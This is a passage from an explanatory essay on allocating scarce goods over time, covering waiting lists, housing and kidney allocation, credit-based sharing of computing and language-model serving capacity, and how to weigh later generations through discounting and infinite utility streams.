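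Calculating the best plan can also be too slow, because the number of possible futures grows very quickly. Friedman and Parkes found this even for simple models of the café, although simple approximations could achieve a high percentage of the greatest possible value. According to Parkes, when the allocator's estimates are close enough to the best plan, nobody can gain more than a little by lying.

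### Envy between busy and quiet times

The most efficient allocation can leave people envious, even if the allocator knows who is coming. Suppose Jonas and Kavya, who value a cone at 100 and 80, are both there only for the first hour. Lena comes alone in the second hour and values a cone at 10. Jonas gets the first cone and pays 80, Kavya gets nothing, and Lena gets the second cone free. The total value of 110 is the highest possible, but Jonas and Kavya would both prefer Lena's free cone to what they got.

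Nobody in the first hour envies anyone else in that hour, since Kavya would be no better off buying a cone for 80 than going without. The envy arises because the price differs between hours.

No set of payments can remove the envy if Lena gets the second cone. Kavya would envy Lena unless Lena were at least 80 worse off in money than Kavya, but if the difference were more than 10, Lena would envy Kavya. The only way to avoid envy is to let the second cone melt, for example by charging 80 in both hours. Sinclair and colleagues found a conflict between envy and waste when the size of later crowds was uncertain, but here the timing of demand alone causes it.

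Supporters of these prices can reply that Lena pays nothing because nobody else could have used her cone, whereas Jonas took one that Kavya wanted. That is a good defence if people come at busy times by chance. It is weaker if some people can only come at busy times, perhaps because of their working hours, since they will pay more or go without every time.

### Willingness to pay and wealth

A more basic objection is that bids depend on what people can pay as well as how much they need something. Suppose a clinic auctions its last dose of a drug. A rich man with a mild illness bids 1,000, and a poor woman whose life is in danger can raise only 200. Both bid honestly, and the man gets the dose. The payments prevent people from exaggerating how much they value the dose, but they can't correct for the fact that money matters less to someone who has a lot of it.

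The theory excludes this problem by assumption. It treats a person's welfare as the value of what they receive minus what they pay, so a given sum counts the same for everyone. It also assumes people can afford to pay what a good is worth to them. Bergemann and Välimäki acknowledge in their 2017 survey that economists know much less about the best rules when people dislike risk or have limited funds. Parkes lists budget limits among the problems his methods leave unsolved.

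One reply is that the allocator can give the money back. Bergemann and Välimäki's mechanism leaves the allocator with a surplus, and they describe work by Athey and Segal on payments that balance in every period, so no money leaves the group. Refunds can reduce inequality in money, but the man still gets the dose. And when the population changes, an equal refund for everyone who turns up would attract people who don't want the good.

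A stronger reply is that the allocator doesn't have to measure value by willingness to pay. A clinic can use a doctor's estimate of how much each patient would benefit, and an organisation can give everyone the same budget of tokens that can't be spent on anything else. The allocator would then still serve whoever gains most, but who that is would no longer depend on wealth. The objection also has little force when all the claimants are programs run by one company, because that company pays for all of them.

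## Use waiting lists or personal budgets

Some goods can't be sold, either because the law forbids it, as it does for human kidneys in most countries, or because the people who need them most have the least money. An allocator can instead let people spend something they hold more equally than money, such as time on a waiting list or an equal budget of credits that are worthless outside the scheme. People who care more about a particular item can then give up more to get it. This defence of waiting lists doesn't assume that whoever has waited longest has a stronger claim, an idea John and Millum reject.

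### Waiting as a price

*Inefficiencies and Congestion in Waiting Lists* gives a small example of how a queue can work like a market. Each person values an item at some number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and each unit of waiting reduces their benefit by 0.02. The best allocation gives the items to people who value them at 0.5 or more, which a price of 0.5 would achieve. A wait of 25 units also reduces the benefit by 0.5, so it deters the same people.

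*Price Discovery in Waiting Lists* (Ashlagi, Leshno and colleagues, 2022) shows that waits adjust to the right length without anyone calculating it. The wait for an item grows by a step when someone chooses that item and falls when a new one arrives, so it fluctuates around the level at which supply equals demand. The size of the steps limits the loss from these fluctuations.

But waiting benefits nobody, whereas the money a buyer pays goes to someone who can spend it. In the example, the people who get items value them at 0.75 on average but lose about 0.5 by waiting, for a net gain of about 0.25. A free lottery among everyone would give the items to people who value them at only 0.5 on average, but nobody would have to wait, so the gain would be the full 0.5. In this example, the lottery's average gain is about twice the queue's, even though it often picks people who want the item less.

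This objection is weaker when there are always far more applicants than homes. The number of people waiting is then about the same under any rule, and the allocator can affect only who gets which home.

Waiting also harms some people more than others. A family in a shelter loses more with each month of waiting than a family in a cramped but tolerable flat, so it will take the first home it is offered, while the other family can wait for a better one.

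### What happens after a refusal

*Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* (Leshno, 2022) studies lists on which applicants choose between items with different expected waits. In a simple version, one flat becomes free each month and is equally likely to be in the north or south district. Half the applicants prefer the north and half prefer the south, and they would wait up to five extra months for a flat in the district they prefer.

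Suppose the city offers a south flat to Petra, who is at the top of the list and prefers the north. She can expect a north flat in two months on average, so she refuses and the offer passes to Quentin. He also prefers the north and, as second in line, can expect a flat there in four months, so he refuses too. The next applicant who prefers the north would have to wait six months and takes the south flat, although somebody further down the list may want it more.

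Leshno finds that random changes in waiting times cause such mismatches, and that a simple randomised rule can reduce them. For example, the city could draw lots for each north flat among everyone who has refused a south one. The third applicant might then be drawn before Petra, so their expected wait falls to about four and a half months. They therefore refuse the south flat too, and the city offers it further down the list.

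| Rule | Most people who will hold out for one district | Flats that go to someone who prefers the other district |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who refuses goes to the bottom of a very long list | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| Refusing costs nothing, and flats go in strict order | 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Refusing costs nothing, and the city draws lots among those holding out | 3 | 1 in 8 |

Under a lottery, Petra is no longer certain to get the next north flat. A pure lottery can also give people less reason to stay in a queue, because waiting longer doesn't improve their chances in the next draw. *Optimal Queue Design* (2023) finds that serving people in order of arrival is necessary for the best result in a wide range of settings, because the order of service affects people's beliefs and incentives while they wait.

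Cities often use lotteries instead of lists. Arnosti and Shi (2020), in *Design of Lotteries and Wait-Lists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, compare a separate lottery for each building with a list on which anyone who refuses an offer loses priority. They prove that the two systems lead to identical outcomes once applicants have adapted to them. A family that turns down a flat either faces the same poor odds in the next lottery or goes to the bottom of the list, so under both systems people feel pressure to accept homes that barely suit them. A common lottery, in which a family's number applies to every building, improves the match because families with good numbers can choose between buildings.

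Providence, Rhode Island, allocates affordable housing by waiting list and New York City by lottery. In *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*, Arnosti and Shi (2019) argue that the two systems should produce similar results. Under either, tenants may often end up far from their family or workplace. Small changes could give applicants a choice of flats, but might also change which families get housing. A family that will accept any flat has an advantage when refusing one hurts an applicant's chances, but loses it when others can safely wait for a flat they like. Arnosti and Shi argue that cities can largely make up for this by using observable characteristics to identify the families most in need.

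What people accept depends on the allocation rule, so reforms are hard to test in advance. In an article for INFORMS (2019), Arnosti and Shi note that a family might refuse a building it once accepted if it expected another offer soon. In 2014, the United States began using a new priority system for kidneys from deceased donors. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Incentives in Wait List Mechanisms*, report that the simulations behind the redesign assumed patients would keep accepting and refusing the same kinds of kidney.

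The same assumption would hide the whole benefit of drawing lots in the housing example, because mismatches fall only if a third applicant becomes willing to wait. It could also make the kidney simulation underestimate how many organs would go to waste under a reform that seems to shorten waits. A patient who moves up the list may start refusing kidneys that they would once have taken, and a kidney deteriorates while doctors look for someone else to accept it.

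### Sitting tenants and newcomers

A housing rule also has to specify whether people who already have a home can move to a better one before newcomers choose. Suppose a student residence has one good room and one bad room. Each student stays for two years, and one new student arrives every year, so there is always one newcomer and one existing tenant.

| Rule | What each later student gets |
|---|---|
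| Newcomers choose first from both rooms | Good room, then bad room |
| Tenants keep their room, and newcomers take the empty one | Either the good room twice or the bad room twice |
| Sitting tenants choose first from both rooms | Bad room, then good room |

Letting tenants keep their rooms is less neutral than it sounds, because which room a student gets then depends entirely on the year they happen to arrive. The other two rules give every later student one good year. If students don't mind which year that is, letting sitting tenants choose first is more efficient, because the student who was already there when the rule began gets the good room instead of the bad one, and nobody who comes later loses.

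That gain depends on new students always arriving. If the residence closes, the last newcomer has had a bad year and never gets the good one. And if students would rather have the good room sooner, the first tenant's gain makes later students worse off.

Priority can also give people a reason to hide their true preferences. Suppose a tenant may take over the turn of anyone who asks for the tenant's room. A newcomer who slightly prefers the garden room might then choose the popular balcony room, because holding it will get them an earlier turn next year.

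Earlier work by Kurino let people arrive and leave in every period but took the dates as given. Jalilzadeh, Planken and de Weerdt, in *Mechanism Design for the Online Allocation of Items without Monetary Payments*, also let people choose when to appear. Their rule has two parts:

- A newcomer gets the best item that is free, or that the allocator can free by moving present holders to items they like at least as much.
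- When someone leaves, the allocator offers any possible improvements to present holders in order of arrival.

The rule never makes a holder worse off. Jalilzadeh and colleagues prove that the rule is efficient and that nobody gains by misstating their preferences or arriving late. Arriving late only moves a person further back in the order for improvements, and holding a popular item doesn't move anyone forward.

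Their proof assumes at least as many items as people, so the rule can assign rooms in a residence with space for everyone but can't decide who gets in when homes are scarce. It also puts the whole burden of protecting tenants on newcomers, who can never take a room from someone who would mind losing it.

### Equal every day but unequal over a month

A budget suits goods that people need repeatedly. It can also give results close to those of a waiting list. *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing*, an early version of Arnosti and Shi's housing paper, shows that if people can save unused lottery tickets for later lotteries, each person has the same chance of getting a home as on a waiting list, and the homes they get are worth as much to them on average.

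One reason to use budgets for shared computers is that dividing capacity equally at every moment can give people unequal totals. Suppose Rosa and Sam share ten processors for 30 days. Rosa wants ten every day. Sam wants none for the first 15 days and 20 a day after that, so each wants 300 processor-days in total. If the allocator divides the processors equally whenever both want them, Rosa gets ten a day for 15 days and then five a day, for a total of 225, while Sam gets 75. An allocator that counted past use could give Sam all ten processors in the second half, and each would end with 150.

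*Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) uses credits as this memory. Each user is guaranteed a minimum, set at a fixed fraction of an equal share, and the rest of the capacity goes into a common pool. Users who need less than their minimum donate the difference to the pool. They earn a credit for every donated unit that somebody borrows, and everyone also gets some free credits each period. Borrowing a unit uses up one credit. When there isn't enough for everybody, the user with the most credits borrows first.

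In their example, three users share six units and want the same total amount over five periods. Each user is guaranteed at least one unit and gets one free credit per period.

| Period | User A: credits at start, units received | User B: credits at start, units received | User C: credits at start, units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3 | 6, 2 | 6, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 6, 0 | 7, 0 |
| 3 | 4, 0 | 8, 3 | 9, 0 |
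| 4 | 6, 1 | 7, 1 | 11, 4 |
| 5 | 7, 1 | 8, 2 | 9, 3 |
| Total units | 8 | 8 | 8 |

User C needs little at first and has the most credits by the time everyone is short. If the allocator instead divided the units equally in each period, A would get ten and C would get five.

Vuppalapati and colleagues also tested the scheme on 15 minutes of memory demand from 100 customers of Snowflake, a cloud database company. They compared the fraction of each customer's demand that was met. With equal division at each moment, the best-off customer's fraction was four times the worst-off customer's. With credits, it was 1.5 times. The system used about 95 percent of its memory under both methods.

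People can also use credits to show how urgent their need is. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022), pairs of people drawn at random from a large population compete for something only one of them can have. Whoever yields gains points, and whoever gets the resource loses some. If people can bid their points, someone with a minor errand can yield today and save points for an emergency. Some evidence from outside computing suggests that rationing over time helps. Verdier and Reeling (2022), in *Welfare Effects of Dynamic Matching*, find that Michigan's system for assigning bear-hunting licences is more efficient than rules that treat each year separately.

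### Whether people gain by lying about their needs

When a rule takes past allocations into account, people have a reason to plan their requests ahead. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that in a version of their scheme with no guaranteed minimum, nobody can gain by exaggerating their needs, because the extra units are useless to them and lower their priority later. But a user can sometimes gain by asking for less than they need now to build up priority for a busier time.

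Users can gain only a limited amount by lying. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, study a rule that keeps users' running totals as equal as possible. They prove that with a single resource, a lie can never raise a user's total by more than half, and that in some cases it can raise it by about 41 percent. To gain this much, the user must know what everyone else will want in future. With four users under the credit scheme, a liar who forecasts this wrongly can end up with a third of the total that honesty would have brought.

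A more serious objection is that equalising totals can harm people who never took anything from anyone. Suppose Rosa and Sam each contributed five of the ten processors. Rosa wants five every day. Sam wants none for ten days and then ten a day for the remaining 20. After ten days Rosa has used 50 processor-days and Sam none, so a rule that equalises totals gives Sam all ten processors for the next five days. Rosa ends the month with 125 processor-days instead of the 150 she would have had by keeping her own processors, even though she owed Sam nothing, since his processors were idle while he was away.

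In *Credit Fairness*, Zahedi and Freeman (2026) simulated 50 users over 500 periods with demand taken from Google's records. Under the credit scheme, about 36 percent of users did worse than they would have alone, although even the worst-off lost only about 4 percent on average.

Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives people priority in recovering what others actually borrowed from them. In the example with Rosa and Sam, nobody borrowed anything in the first ten days, so Rosa keeps her five processors throughout. In their simulations, nobody lost by sharing, but users fared less equally. Relative to what each had contributed, the worst-off user got 26 percent as much as the best-off, compared with 39 percent under the credit scheme.

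Zahedi and Freeman also prove that no rule can at once protect lenders in this way, waste nothing, be strategyproof and treat users the same regardless of their names. In their proof, a user pretends to need nothing in the first of five periods and ends with 4.5 useful units instead of 4. Hossain (2019), in *Sharing is Caring*, found the same weakness in a related scheme that rewards people for what they actually release to others. Under that scheme, users never gain by asking for too much, but they may gain by asking for too little.

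### What credit a newcomer should start with

All these schemes compare people's histories, and a newcomer doesn't have one. If the allocator counts only what each person has received, a newcomer starts at zero and looks like the most neglected person. Suppose two users have each received 1,000 units over a year. A rule that equalises totals would give everything to a third user who joins now, until they also had 1,000.

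Vuppalapati and colleagues give a newcomer the average balance of the existing users, which treats the newcomer like someone who has lent as much as they have borrowed. They admit that fairness is "relatively ill-defined" when users come and go quickly, and their scheme is meant mainly for teams that share a company's computers for a long time.

*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a scheduler for a language-model server whose clients come and go all the time. The scheduler counts the tokens (short pieces of text) processed for each client, and the client with the lowest count goes next. In the paper's tests, a token the model writes counts twice as much as one it reads.

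When a client with no waiting requests sends a new one, the scheduler raises that client's counter to the lowest counter among those already waiting. Suppose the waiting clients are at 900 and 1,000. A client that returns with 200 starts at 900, so it gains no priority from its time away. A client that returns with 1,500 stays at 1,500, so its past heavy use still counts.

This rule limits the gap in service between two clients while both have requests waiting. On a server with room for 10,000 tokens at a time, the gap never exceeds 40,000 weighted tokens, however long they wait. Sheng and colleagues also tested a version that never raised the counters. One client made light use of the server for five minutes, and then both clients sent more than it could handle. The light user got much more than half of the service in the second phase, whereas the two clients got about the same when the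 counters were raised.

When Sam returns after 15 days away, Sheng and colleagues' rule gives him and Rosa five processors a day each, so Rosa ends the month with 225 processor-days and Sam with 75. A rule that equalises totals gives Rosa no processors for the next 15 days. If Sam owns half the processors and Rosa has been using them, he has a good case for getting that time back. If he is just a customer who had no work to send, it is hard to see why Rosa should give up her share to make up for capacity that would otherwise have been wasted.

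Several later schedulers changed what the counters measure. *Equinox* (2025) charges clients less for a request that has taken a long time, so clients earn credit for waiting, but not for being away. *Justitia* (2025) measures fairness by when a job finishes instead of by its share at each moment. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) admits new requests from clients below their fair share, unless this would make requests already in progress miss their deadlines.

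*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Duru, a system for serving AI agents, which are programs that call a language model many times to complete one task. Duru calculates a score for each agent by dividing the service it was entitled to under equal sharing by the service it has received. A score above 1 means that the agent has fallen behind. A new agent has received no service, so the score would require dividing by zero. Duru instead divides by an estimate of the work needed for the agent's next few steps. If those steps need a tenth of a second and the agent is entitled to a quarter of a machine, its score reaches 1 after 0.4 seconds of waiting. The agent gets no credit for the time before it arrived, but it quickly gains priority if the system keeps it waiting.

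Newcomers need this protection because efficient systems tend to favour agents that are already running. Keeping an agent's data in memory while it uses another tool saves work when it returns, but leaves less room for others. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, where lower scores are better, this improved the typical agent's score from 1.4 to 1.0 but worsened the score that only the unluckiest 1 percent exceeded from 6.6 to 10.7. Across their tests, Duru cut the score for the unluckiest 1 percent by an average of 44 percent compared with existing systems, while achieving 92 to 127 percent of those systems' throughput.

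### Inflation, false names and early departures

Credits can lose their value if the allocator keeps issuing them. Suppose people bid credits for access, and everyone gets 100 on joining and a few more each week. After some years the typical member may hold 500, and a newcomer with 100 will almost always be outbid. Starting newcomers at the average balance solves this. Zahedi and Freeman go further and require that the total number of credits never grow, since each credit is a claim on a limited resource.

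Giving users too few credits can also waste resources. In Vuppalapati and colleagues' scheme, a user who runs out of credits can't borrow spare units, so those units go unused. The researchers avoid this by giving everyone an enormous starting balance. This does no harm in their scheme because only the differences between balances affect who goes first, but it wouldn't work where people bid their credits.

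False identities are a bigger problem, because people can get the same treatment as newcomers by pretending to be new. If newcomers start with the average balance of 100 and Rosa has 20 left, she can leave and come back under another name with 100. In Sheng and colleagues' scheduler, a client whose counter is at 1,500 can open a new account and start at 900. Someone with two accounts can also collect two shares, as companies did when RIPE NCC limited each member to one block of internet addresses.

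The allocator could start newcomers with a low balance, which removes the advantage of taking a new name but also penalizes genuine newcomers. Checking people's identities is usually better. Affordable housing lotteries often forbid duplicate entries, and *Stable and envy-free lottery allocations for affordable housing* (Wang, Ma and Zhang, 2023) presents an allocation that works under such a rule. Duru counts an AI agent and all the helper agents it starts as one claimant with one equal share, so an agent can't get more by splitting itself up. A user could still start several separate agents, so a service would need to know which of them belong to the same customer.

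Credits also lose their value when people leave. Someone who expects to leave next week has no reason to yield today, and someone who has yielded for months may have to leave before getting anything back, just as a patient may die on a waiting list. Giving lenders priority, as LendRecoup does, shortens their wait for repayment but can't guarantee that they will be repaid.

Debts can also disappear when a borrower leaves. Suppose Rosa borrows 75 processor-days from Sam and then leaves, and Uma takes her place with five processors of her own. LendRecoup was designed for a fixed group. If Uma starts with a balance of zero, the rule guarantees her those five processors whenever she needs them, so Sam can recover his loan only from what she doesn't use. If the allocator instead gave Sam first use of Uma's processors, she would be repaying a loan that only Rosa benefited from.

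The allocator could let people sell their credits when they leave, which would pay them for the times they yielded to others. But *A self-contained karma economy* points out that when credits can be traded, wealthy people keep a systematic advantage in getting the resource, and avoiding that advantage was a reason to use credits instead of money.

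## Equal or discounted weight for later generations

Someone who will be born in 2150 can't join a waiting list or save up credits today, so the allocator has to decide how much to leave for them. If the stock is fixed and there is no last generation, the generations can't all receive an equal share above zero.

Suppose an aquifer holds a billion litres and never refills. A hundred generations could have 10 million litres each, and a million generations could have 1,000 litres each. If generations continue forever, any equal share above zero will eventually empty the aquifer, so the only possible equal share is zero, which wastes all the water. *Intergenerational Egalitarianism* (Piacquadio, 2014) gives the example of a single unit shared among infinitely many people, where equality and efficiency conflict for the same reason.

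### Regrowth and investment

The conflict disappears if the resource regrows. If a stock of 1,000 tonnes of fish grows by 2 percent a year, people can catch 20 tonnes a year forever.

Investment can have the same effect for some resources that don't regrow. Robert Solow showed in 1974 that a society with a fixed stock of oil or minerals can sometimes keep consumption constant forever by building up machines and other capital to replace what it uses. John Hartwick's 1977 rule for doing this is to invest all the income from the resource, after extraction costs, and consume the rest.

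Suppose a society with a constant population can produce the same output with an eighth of the oil whenever its capital doubles. Its capital is at first worth four years of output, and each year the society invests its oil income, a tenth of output. Capital doubles after 40 years and triples after 80, so annual oil use falls to an eighth and then to a twenty-seventh of its starting level. Total use never exceeds 20 years' worth at the starting rate, so a stock of that size lasts forever.

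Whether a finite stock of a resource can last depends on how well capital can replace the resource. If doubling the capital only halved the oil needed, annual use would fall too slowly and any stock would run out. Drinking water may be harder to replace than oil.

### The case for equal weight

Instead of keeping consumption constant, the society in the example could invest more, so that later people live better, or invest less and live better now. To choose, it has to decide how much a later generation's welfare counts.

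*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) traces the ideal of equal regard to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who argued that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. Frank Ramsey agreed in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. He called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and blamed the practice on weak imagination (quoted in Lauwers, 2009, *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*). Nobody chooses when to be born, and later people can't bargain with those who use the resource first.

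Even a small discount has large effects over long periods. The table compares a yearly discount of 2 percent with one of 0.1 percent, which an allocator might use to account for the risk that humanity dies out in any given year.

| Years from now | Weight at 2 percent | Weight at 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.00005 | 0.61 |

At 2 percent, one death today counts as much as seven deaths in 100 years' time, or about 20,000 deaths in 500 years' time.

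People may discount for three different reasons. Sidgwick and Ramsey object only to pure time preference, which gives a person's welfare less weight simply because it comes later.

Uncertainty about whether later generations will exist is a different reason to discount their benefits. If there is a 10 percent chance that nobody will be alive in 100 years, the allocator can give a benefit planned for that date a weight of 0.90 and still count everyone who does live equally. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) take this kind of approach. They derive a utilitarian objective by asking what someone would choose without knowing which person they would be, and they allow population size to be uncertain.

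The third reason is that later people may be richer. If incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year, people in 100 years will be about 4.4 times as rich as people today. If the value of an extra pound falls in proportion to income, it will be worth about 0.23 times as much to them as to people today. An allocator would make the same adjustment between a rich person and a poor person alive today. The adjustment reverses if later people are poorer, and it may not apply to water as it does to money. A later generation could have more machines but less groundwater, so each litre would matter more.

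### The case for discounting

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived discounting without assuming that later people matter less. He proved that a few simple conditions for giving numerical scores to plans that run forever imply a preference for earlier benefits, at least for broad classes of plans. One condition, continuity, is that a slight change in a plan changes its score only slightly. Another, stationarity, applies when two plans treat the first generation identically. Removing that generation and moving all later ones one period earlier must not change how the plans rank. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* also lists boundedness, which means that some plan has the highest score and some plan the lowest.

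Giving every generation equal weight can make it impossible to score a plan that never ends. Suppose a plan's score is the first generation's welfare plus b times the score of the rest of the plan. If every generation gets 1 unit of welfare forever, removing the first generation leaves the same plan, so the score V must satisfy V = 1 + bV. When b is 0.98, V is 50. When b is 1, which weights every generation equally, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no number satisfies.

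Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern report that the economist Kenneth Arrow accepted the force of Koopmans' argument, "perhaps rather reluctantly". According to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, Koopmans himself was uncomfortable with the result. His original conditions had technical flaws, including an unintended limit on how large utility could be, but Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) fixed them.

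Equal weight can also be extremely demanding. Over an endless future, even a tiny permanent gain adds up to more than any finite loss today. An allocator that added up everybody's welfare could therefore require the present generation to give up nearly everything so that each later generation would be slightly better off. This result comes from adding up welfare as well as from weighting people equally, so an allocator could weight everyone equally and still not make a poor generation sacrifice for richer ones.

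Discounting can be just as hard to defend when the present generation is the richer one. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years, the present one has 10 units of welfare, and all later ones will have 1. If the present generation accepted 8, every later one could have 2. At a yearly discount of 2 percent, the later gains total only 1.56 units, less than the 2 given up, so the allocator rejects the sacrifice. Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden, in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, describe a compromise that stays within Koopmans' general framework but adds a condition called Hammond equity for the future. Under this condition, the allocator can't reject a sacrifice that benefits all later generations equally and leaves the present one better off than they are.

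Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes another compromise, in which neither the present nor the future may dictate the choice. Under ordinary discounting, if welfare has an upper and a lower limit, one plan's early lead can be so large that nothing after a certain date could change the ranking. An allocator can avoid this by adding to the discounted total a term for the level at which welfare settles in the long run. Chichilnisky proves that rankings meeting both conditions exist, and shows that in an economy that depends on a renewable resource, they can lead to different plans than discounting does.

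### Why equal treatment is hard to define

Economists usually represent the future as an endless list of numbers, one for each generation's welfare. Under finite anonymity, swapping the welfare levels of finitely many generations makes a list neither better nor worse. Under the Pareto condition, a list becomes better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

Anonymity allows only finitely many swaps because unlimited swapping contradicts the Pareto condition. For example, the lists 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so matching the ones in order and the zeros in order turns the first list into the second. If every rearrangement were allowed, the lists would be equally good. But they differ only in the second generation, which is better off in the second list, so the Pareto condition makes that list better. Some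 infinite rearrangements can still be allowed. Lauwers describes a stronger anonymity condition that is compatible with the Pareto condition and makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good.

Even finite anonymity causes difficulties. *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) shows that no continuous ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto condition. Suppose that two lists count as close when they match for many generations from the start. Give 1 unit to the first generation and nothing to anyone else. Moving that unit to the thousandth or millionth generation swaps only two entries, so under finite anonymity the new list is exactly as good. The further the unit moves, the longer the list matches a list of zeros. A continuous ranking must therefore treat the original list as no better than all zeros, but the Pareto condition makes it better. Diamond's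 result also holds if two lists count as close only when every generation's welfare is close.

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that giving up continuity isn't enough to let the allocator give each list a numerical score. For some family of lists, as numerous as the points on a line, the scores would have to leave a separate gap for each list, with no two gaps overlapping. Each gap would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because fractions can be numbered one by one and the points on a line can't.

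An allocator could instead rank the lists without scoring them. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking with both properties exists. Zame outlines the method, which starts by ranking one list above another if some finite reordering of the first is better under the Pareto condition. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a general theorem guarantees that all the gaps can be filled consistently.

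### A ranking that nobody can write down

That theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one item from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for picking. Zame proves that mathematicians can't show the ranking exists if they keep the other usual axioms of set theory but replace the axiom of choice with a weaker one that is enough for nearly all of economics. He also proves that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a specific ranking and prove that it has both properties.

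Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, for lists in which each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1. He cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared this sort of proof to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find it. Dubey and Laguzzi (2023) extend this work in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*.

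Zame also claimed that any such ranking would treat almost all pairs of lists as ties. But in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen show that a ranking with both properties can have almost no ties. Zame's other theorems still hold, so nobody could state such a ranking.

This matters for an allocator that has to compute its decisions, because a program is a finite written definition. Nobody can write a program and prove that it would correctly rank every possible pair of endless lists. But an allocator only needs to compare plans that someone can describe. If all its plans eventually settle into a repeating pattern, it can use a simple rule that ranks every pair and has both properties:

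1. Choose the plan with the higher average welfare in the long run.
2. If the averages are equal, keep running totals for both plans and choose the one that is ahead on average.

For example, the plans 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … have the same long-run average. The first plan's lead in running total alternates between 1 and 0 and so averages half a unit, which means the first plan ranks higher under the rule.

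### Overtaking and maximin

Two older criteria are easy to state for any list, but each has a drawback. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Maximin compares only the worst-off generation in each plan. The table applies both criteria and the two discount rates to three choices, assuming a generation lasts 25 years.

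| Plans | 2 percent discount | 0.1 percent discount | Overtaking | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10, then 4 forever. B: 3, then 5 forever | A | B | B | A |
| C: 1, 0, 1, 0, … D: 0, 1, 0, 1, … | C | C | Not ranked | Tie |
| E: 5 forever. F: 5, then 6 forever | F | F | F | Tie |

Overtaking satisfies finite anonymity and the Pareto condition, but it leaves pairs such as C and D unranked. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no numerical score can reproduce the overtaking rankings.

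Maximin ranks every pair but violates the Pareto condition, because it treats E and F as equally good. It can also keep a poor society poor. Suppose every generation will have 3 units unless the first accepts 2 so that all later ones have 10. Under maximin, the plan is worse because the lowest level would fall from 3 to 2. Leximin reduces ties by comparing the second worst-off when the worst-off are equal, and so on. Lauwers describes a complete version of leximin for endless lists, but it depends on another mathematical object that nobody can construct explicitly.

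The small discount for extinction avoids many of these difficulties without favouring earlier people simply because they live earlier. With a constant yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years, so the expected total welfare is finite as long as each generation's welfare has an upper limit. But if the risk falls quickly enough, the expected total may be infinite again.

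### Generations as claimants in fair division

All these criteria assume that the allocator can measure each generation's welfare on a common scale. Fair division avoids this assumption by comparing what people receive. Piacquadio takes this approach, treating each generation as one claimant with its own tastes, and finds a conflict that arises even when the future is finite.

His simplest example has two claimants, who could live in different places or at different times. Suppose an early generation has 2 units of grain and 1 of timber. Half of any grain it saves will rot, while any timber it saves will double. The early generation values grain at 1 per unit and timber at 1.5, while the later generation values grain at 1.5 and timber at 1.

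| Division | Early generation receives | Later generation receives | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 2 grain | 2 timber | 2 |
| Identical bundles | 2/3 grain, 2/3 timber | 2/3 grain, 2/3 timber | 1.67 |

In the efficient division, each generation would value the other's bundle at 3, so each envies the other. They can't swap, because there was only 1 unit of timber at the start and it took time to become 2. Giving both generations identical bundles would remove the envy but leave both worse off. Piacquadio proves that every efficient division in this example leaves somebody envious.

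He then replaces envy-freeness with two much weaker conditions. No-domination requires that no generation get less of every good than another. Equal treatment of equals requires that generations with the same tastes be equally satisfied with what they get. Even these two conditions can conflict with efficiency once there are four generations and two goods that grow at different rates.

Suppose saved grain multiplies four times as fast as saved timber. The first and third generations care equally about both goods, while the second and fourth care mostly about timber. Because grain grows faster, an efficient plan gives later generations more grain relative to timber. In Piacquadio's model, depending on how strongly the second and fourth generations prefer timber, the first two generations can be required to consume grain and timber in a ratio of 1 to 1, and the last two in a ratio of 16 to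 1.

| Generation | Main taste | Grain | Timber |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both equally | 1 | 1 |
| Second | Timber | 1 | 1 |
| Third | Both equally | 4 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | Timber | 9.2 | 0.57 |

The third generation is as satisfied as the first, and the fourth as the second, but the third gets less than half as much of each good as the fourth. Giving the third more would make it better off than the first, which has the same tastes, and giving the fourth less would make it worse off than the second. Changing the first two generations' shares doesn't help, because they consume the goods in the same ratio and one would then dominate the other.

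The gap widens as the growth rates diverge. If grain multiplies 100 times as fast as timber, the fourth generation gets about 91 times as much of both goods as the third. Piacquadio proves that no efficient rule can always satisfy both conditions, even if each generation need get only some fixed fraction, however small, of what the condition requires.

### Near or distant equality

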